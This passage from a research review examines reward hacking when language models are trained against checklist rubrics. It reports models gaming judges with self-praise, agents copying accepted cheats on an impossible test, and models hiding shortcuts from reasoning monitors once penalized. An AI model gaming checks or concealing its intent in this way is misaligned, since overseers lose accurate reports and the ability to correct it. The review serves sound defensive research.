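Updating the checklist raised the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over keeping the starting checklist, and the advantage grew as training went on. The starting material mattered about as much. In a shorter experiment without updates, the average over four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with checklists based on a search, to 55.6 with checklists that GPT-4.1 wrote without searching, and to 54.8 with one general prompt for all questions. All four benchmarks also grade by checklist, so the results may overstate the method's benefit.

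DR Tulu's method of keeping the criteria with the widest spread resembles POW3R, which made gaming worse in Yang and colleagues' test. DR Tulu may behave differently because it replaces its criteria, which gives the model less time to learn a trick for any one of them. Nobody has tested the two ideas side by side.

Adding new criteria takes a lot of computation. With 1,500 general prompts and three passes through them, OnlineRubrics needs o3-mini to make 36,000 comparisons on top of the normal grading. DR Tulu's final training run took 27,000 GPU-hours in total, but the study doesn't give a separate figure for updating the criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which improves a checklist for each question over several rounds, notes that the computation required rises with every round. It also warns that the model comparing answers may misjudge work it can't check, such as complex code.

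Updating the checklist also fixes gaps in the checklist more than it fixes errors by the judge. A judge that is biased toward self-praise, as in CHERRL, can show the same bias when it grades the new criteria.

### When a penalty hides the shortcut

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes say there that they are taking a shortcut. Penalizing such statements can make a model less open about its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google penalized them by accident in one training run, when a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

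The model may still have taken fewer shortcuts overall, but anyone who counted only the ones it admitted would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty on copied text in the experiments by Pham and colleagues backfired in a similar way, but the penalty on reasoning also removed evidence that developers could have used to find the problem.

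*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites two related results. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when a monitor's verdict on their reasoning became part of the reward, strongly trained agents kept cheating and hid their intent. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found concealment even when the penalty applied only to a model's final actions. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee honest reasoning.

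### How accepted cheats spread without training

Vaid's own experiments show that a false credit can spread between agents whose weights never change. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test or report the fault. In this report's terms, the test is a code check with a bad criterion, and it acts as an approval gate.

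Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated more when one sentence in the instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

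Catching cheats didn't always prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Agents could see that the cheat was unacceptable, but they could also see working code for a test that no honest program could pass. Deleting rejected cheats from shared records might therefore work better than labelling them, although Vaid didn't test this.

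Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat gained approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

The habit was also less persistent than one learned in training. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The danger would be greater if a developer later trained a model on the accepted work, including the cheats.

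Models differed widely, and newer ones weren't always more honest. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated in one experiment, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 9% for the much older GPT-4.1. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 58% and 86%, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in a different setup, Hu and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so results from one test don't reliably predict how a developer's models will behave in another.

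## Writing and scoring checklists that are harder to game

Rubric Dropout and updated checklists counter gaming while a model is training. Developers can also fix a checklist and its scoring method before anyone uses them.

### Adding a criterion for each known trick

The simplest repair is to add a criterion that forbids a known trick. In early runs described in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the model wrote overviews instead of responses. The researchers then added the same "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its tone suits the context.

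Because the score is a weighted average, an overview that fails the new requirement loses only that requirement's points. On a checklist with four other criteria weighted 50 each, an overview that managed to meet all four would still score 67 out of 100. The requirement also combines several questions, and judges often give credit for compound criteria that an answer only partly meets.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model misled the judge by adding lines like "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They then added two criteria to every checklist. One requires the response to be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

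They write that this fully solved the problem, but they compare responses without counting how often the tricks appeared. In the example they print, a teacher wants number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the two criteria, the model followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set. With the criteria, it wrote only five jokes. But all five involve fruit or vegetables, compared with four of the five in the cluttered version, so the response was cleaner but no better at following that instruction.

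He and colleagues also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They again illustrate the effect with one example, a birthday invitation that may contain only five exclamation marks. The model trained under the original judge counted its exclamation marks in the response and rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The model trained under the improved judge wrote a single tidy invitation but still broke the limit, using ten exclamation marks.

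### All-or-nothing scoring

A stricter scoring rule makes isolated tricks less effective. He et al. normally gave a response a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a fractional reward (the share of criteria met) and a hybrid that averages the two. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every criterion in three parts of their benchmark. System prompts are standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation.

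| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The hybrid row contains an error, because its three results average 52.8, not the reported 55.7. The hybrid did better than the fractional reward if the reported average is right, but worse if the three results are. The fractional row may also have two figures swapped, since it shows the only model in the paper that does worse on complex instructions than on instructions from earlier turns. A swap would not change the row's average.

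The comparison between 58.1 and 53.6 is safer, and it favours all-or-nothing scoring. But the benchmark also counts a response as a success only if it meets every criterion, so all-or-nothing training had the advantage of rewarding what the test measured.

If an answer scores only when it meets every criterion, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing unless the answer also meets all the others. The drawback is that when answers rarely pass, many groups contain only answers that score 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, independently. It will pass the whole list about 11% of the time, and a group of eight such answers will contain no passing answer 40% of the time. If the chance per criterion is 60%, 95% of groups will contain no passing answer.

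All-or-nothing scoring would have given the medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues almost nothing to learn from, because even after training it met checklist items worth less than half of the total weight. The problem was probably much milder for Llama 4 Maverick, which already passed about half of the AdvancedIF prompts before training.

The rule also magnifies a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of met criteria would give a perfect answer a score of 0 on about a quarter of ten-item checklists.

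### Measuring how easily a judge is fooled

Developers can look for unknown tricks by attacking the checklist themselves. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) do this at Amazon in *PReMISE* for reusable checklists, which apply the same criteria to many prompts. They worry about vague criteria like "helpful, factual, and clear", under which a judge might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30.

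For each criterion, an attacking model (Kimi-K2-Thinking) writes 500 responses designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores each one from 0 to 10. A third model, Mistral-Large-3, then examines the high-scoring responses without seeing the scores and decides which of them are exploits. The *verified fool rate* is

$$\text{VFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[J_i\ge\tau]\,V_i.$$

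$N$ is the number of attacks and $J_i$ is the judge's score for attack $i$. The bracketed term is 1 if that score reaches the threshold $\tau$, which is 7 here, and 0 otherwise. $V_i$ is 1 if the third model finds an exploit. If 300 of 500 attacks score at least 7 and 232 of those are exploits, the rate is 232/500, or 46.4%. The rate includes both judge errors and checklist gaps without separating them.

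To lower the rate, a model studies cases where the judge went wrong and rewrites the criterion using seven kinds of repair:

| Repair | Effect on the criterion |
|---|---|
| Applicability gate | Limits it to prompts where it makes sense |
| Do-not-reward clause | Names surface features that earn nothing |
| Maximum-score cap | Keeps the score low if there is a fatal flaw |
| Decomposition | Splits a criterion that mixes several qualities |
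| Observable wording | Replaces an abstract quality with things a judge can look for |
| False-positive anchor | Describes a known exploit and rules it out |
| Non-compensation rule | Stops success on one part from making up for failure on another |

One criterion originally read "Demonstrates domain expertise." The repaired version adds that citing papers without discussing their content, or listing technical terms without applying them, doesn't count. Repaired criteria are limited to 150 words and two clauses against gaming, which keeps them from turning into lists of tricks.

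The researchers kept a repair only if, on held-out examples, it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement among judges. On average, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. When they ignored agreement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, but alpha dropped to 0.488.

### Agreement is not resistance

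Developers often test a checklist by asking whether different judges reach the same verdicts. Roy and colleagues show that agreement is a poor guide to how easily a checklist can be gamed. They compared checklists from several automatic methods. Those from Inverse CAI had fairly high agreement, at 0.558, but a fool rate of 51.7%, while those from Auto-Rubric had agreement of only 0.319 and a fool rate of 29.7%.

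But low agreement doesn't make a checklist safe either. The AgentEval method, which produced four broad criteria such as accuracy and clarity, had the highest agreement (0.582) and a fool rate of only 33.0%.

A checklist can also have a low fool rate merely because its criteria rarely apply. Many of Auto-Rubric's criteria concern a single question, such as how to replace an outdated function in a text editor. On one dataset, the average criterion applied to 3% of prompts, so the attacker rarely had much to exploit. More widely applicable criteria are easier to target. For example, if a criterion requires claims based on evidence, the attacker can add citations and technical vocabulary to unsupported claims.

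The fool rate depends on the third model's verdicts, which the researchers checked against three human annotators on 42 responses. The model labeled 22 of them exploits, and the human majority agreed on 16. It missed 3 of the 19 that the majority considered exploits. Roy's team describes the fool rate as a lower bound because a better attacker might find more weaknesses, but the model's false alarms inflate the rate.

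The repaired checklist was also no better at identifying the responses people prefer (64.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0% before the repairs). When the judges gave one overall verdict on each pair of responses, all three did better with no checklist than with the unrepaired one. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without it and 65.2% with it. A separate repair, which dropped criteria that didn't favour the preferred responses, raised accuracy to 68.6% but left the fool rate at 43.2%. The study didn't train a model on any of these checklists, so it doesn't show whether it matters more that a checklist is easy to fool or that it is a poor guide to quality.

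### Attacking a checklist before training

RubricArmor, the method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, propose, makes attack and repair part of writing the checklist, and they tested the result in training. It writes a separate checklist for each question. In their example, the user asks for the capital of France, and the first checklist tests only whether the answer names Paris. The method then works in rounds:

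1. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it. Here, the answer names Paris but places it in Asia.
2. The judge grades this answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge, which sees neither the checklist nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. If the quality judge confirms the defect, a repair agent makes the smallest change that would catch it, such as adding a criterion about where Paris is.
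4. The judge grades the same answer again. If it now fails a criterion, a reviewer checks that the change caught the defect and that valid answers can still pass.

The next round attacks the repaired checklist. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. The checklists hardly grow; on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

The researchers measured the quality of the checklists by how often the better of two answers got the higher score, using pairs in which the better answer was known. Averaged over nine test sets, this happened 77.09% of the time with RubricArmor, 73.97% with the best rival method, and 70.11% with checklists written in a single step.

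The researchers also tested two versions of the method with parts left out. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.80% when it wrote answers that met the checklist but weren't deliberately bad. They conclude that the attacker needs to write actual answers and make them deliberately bad. However, both versions also skipped the quality judge's confirmation, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from repairing defects that weren't real.

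Some of the gain may have little to do with gaming, because the repair agent has to include the facts needed to apply each criterion, which can put the right answer on the checklist. For the same reason, the choice of model that writes the checklist matters a great deal. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, RubricArmor raised accuracy from 62.10% to 73.63% when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the checklists. Checklists that DeepSeek-v4-Flash wrote in a single step, without any attacks, reached 83.47%.

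For the training test, the researchers wrote checklists for about 2,000 real user questions and trained three small models with GRPO. They compared five measures for each model, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 cases. The other two were near ties on win rates that don't adjust for length or style. These are the AlpacaEval win rates after adjusting for length, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Best rival checklist | RubricArmor |
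|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

The advantage over the best rival is small, and the 15 results are less independent than they seem because several measures score the same responses. The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. They didn't track false credits or a reference judge's scores during training.

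The runs were also short, at about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 questions in batches of 128), so gaming might not have had time to appear. The earliest gaming in the CHERRL experiments began after more than 47 updates, though the size of an update differs between studies.

### Giving the judge less to get wrong

Even a well-written checklist fails if the judge misapplies it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Huawei to prevent this while training a model on questions about images.

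Their first principle is to use code wherever possible. Suppose the task is to read a clock in a picture. A language model extracts the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The model must extract a value rather than judge whether the response is correct. Otherwise a developer could rewrite any difficult criterion as a true-or-false question, let the model answer it, and have the program check only for the word "true". A judge decides the criteria that code can't handle.

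The second principle is to give each model only the evidence it needs. The extractor doesn't get the correct time, because it might copy that time even if the response never states one. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the picture, because either might read the clock itself and credit the response with that reading.

The third is to preserve distinctions that a simple sum would hide. Some text-matching metrics can score a response above 0.9 whether it has one mistake or ten, so the method stretches the scores within each group. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, all above the pass threshold, become 1, 0.78 and 0.5. The method also separates essential criteria from additional ones. A response that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets no reward, however well it does on the rest.

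This is a compromise between fractional and all-or-nothing scoring, but the published formulas can make it very strict. After the stretching, any response below the best in its group counts as only partly meeting the criterion. A response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria would therefore get nothing if another response in the group scored 0.99 on both.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three sets of questions and compared their method with ordinary training based on final-answer checks. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks.

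| Training questions | Final-answer checks | Robust checklist reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The text says the gain on OpenMMR was the smallest, but according to these figures it was the largest. For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark average, which makes all the trained scores somewhat optimistic. They also didn't train a model on an ordinary checklist reward, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the robust scoring from the effect of having a checklist.

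A separate test of the scoring is more informative. The researchers wrote 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often the scoring model gave undeserved credit, in percent:

| Set-up | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits on what the model sees | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
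| No code checks | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses, accuracy was between 94.6% and 95.3% in all four set-ups and was highest without the code checks, so a developer who tested only ordinary responses would have had no reason to choose the safer design.

The safer design still gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of cases where the response was a deliberate attack. The rate was higher for criteria checked by code (21.4%) than for those left to the judge (13.7%). The code compares values exactly, but a language model extracts them, and an attack can mislead that model.

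### Tricks that nobody lists

The added criteria, the repairs in PReMISE and the rounds in RubricArmor all depend on a person or model detecting a defect. Even after the checklist for the question about France covers the city's location, an answer can still claim that Paris lies on the Rhine. Nobody can list every such falsehood in advance, which is one reason checklists contain so few absence criteria.

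A general criterion such as "Contains no false statements" covers every factual error, but the judge has to work out which statements are false. Criteria of this kind may have missed most of the errors in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

RubricArmor stops when its attacks stop leading to repairs, but the checklist may still have defects that the attacker can't find. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one model wrote the checklist, attacked it, confirmed the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them. Suppose that model has wrongly learned that a fever lasting more than a day means a bacterial infection. The attacker won't flag this claim as a defect, and if it did, the quality judge would reject the attack. The model might even write the claim into the checklist as something a good answer should include, and further rounds wouldn't correct it.

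Using different models for these roles should help where their judgments differ. PReMISE used models from three companies, and people still disagreed with the third model on 6 of the 22 exploits it reported. Song's team found that leading models can all miss the same serious flaw. When that happens, adding another model won't expose the flaw.

The attacker also searches differently from a model in training. It looks for an answer with a serious defect that it can describe, and RubricArmor's quality judge rejects anything minor. Training can reinforce a feature without anyone describing it, even if the feature does little harm in any single answer. The friendly closing phrases in the CHERRL experiments spread because they earned a bonus, although they would probably not have counted as a serious defect.

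Training also gives a model many more chances to find flaws in a checklist. RubricArmor attacks each checklist in at most seven rounds, while even its short training runs produced about 48,000 answers each, and a trick learned on one question can carry over to others. Yang's team therefore presents its repairs as a complement to methods that work during training, such as Rubric Dropout, but it didn't train a model using both.
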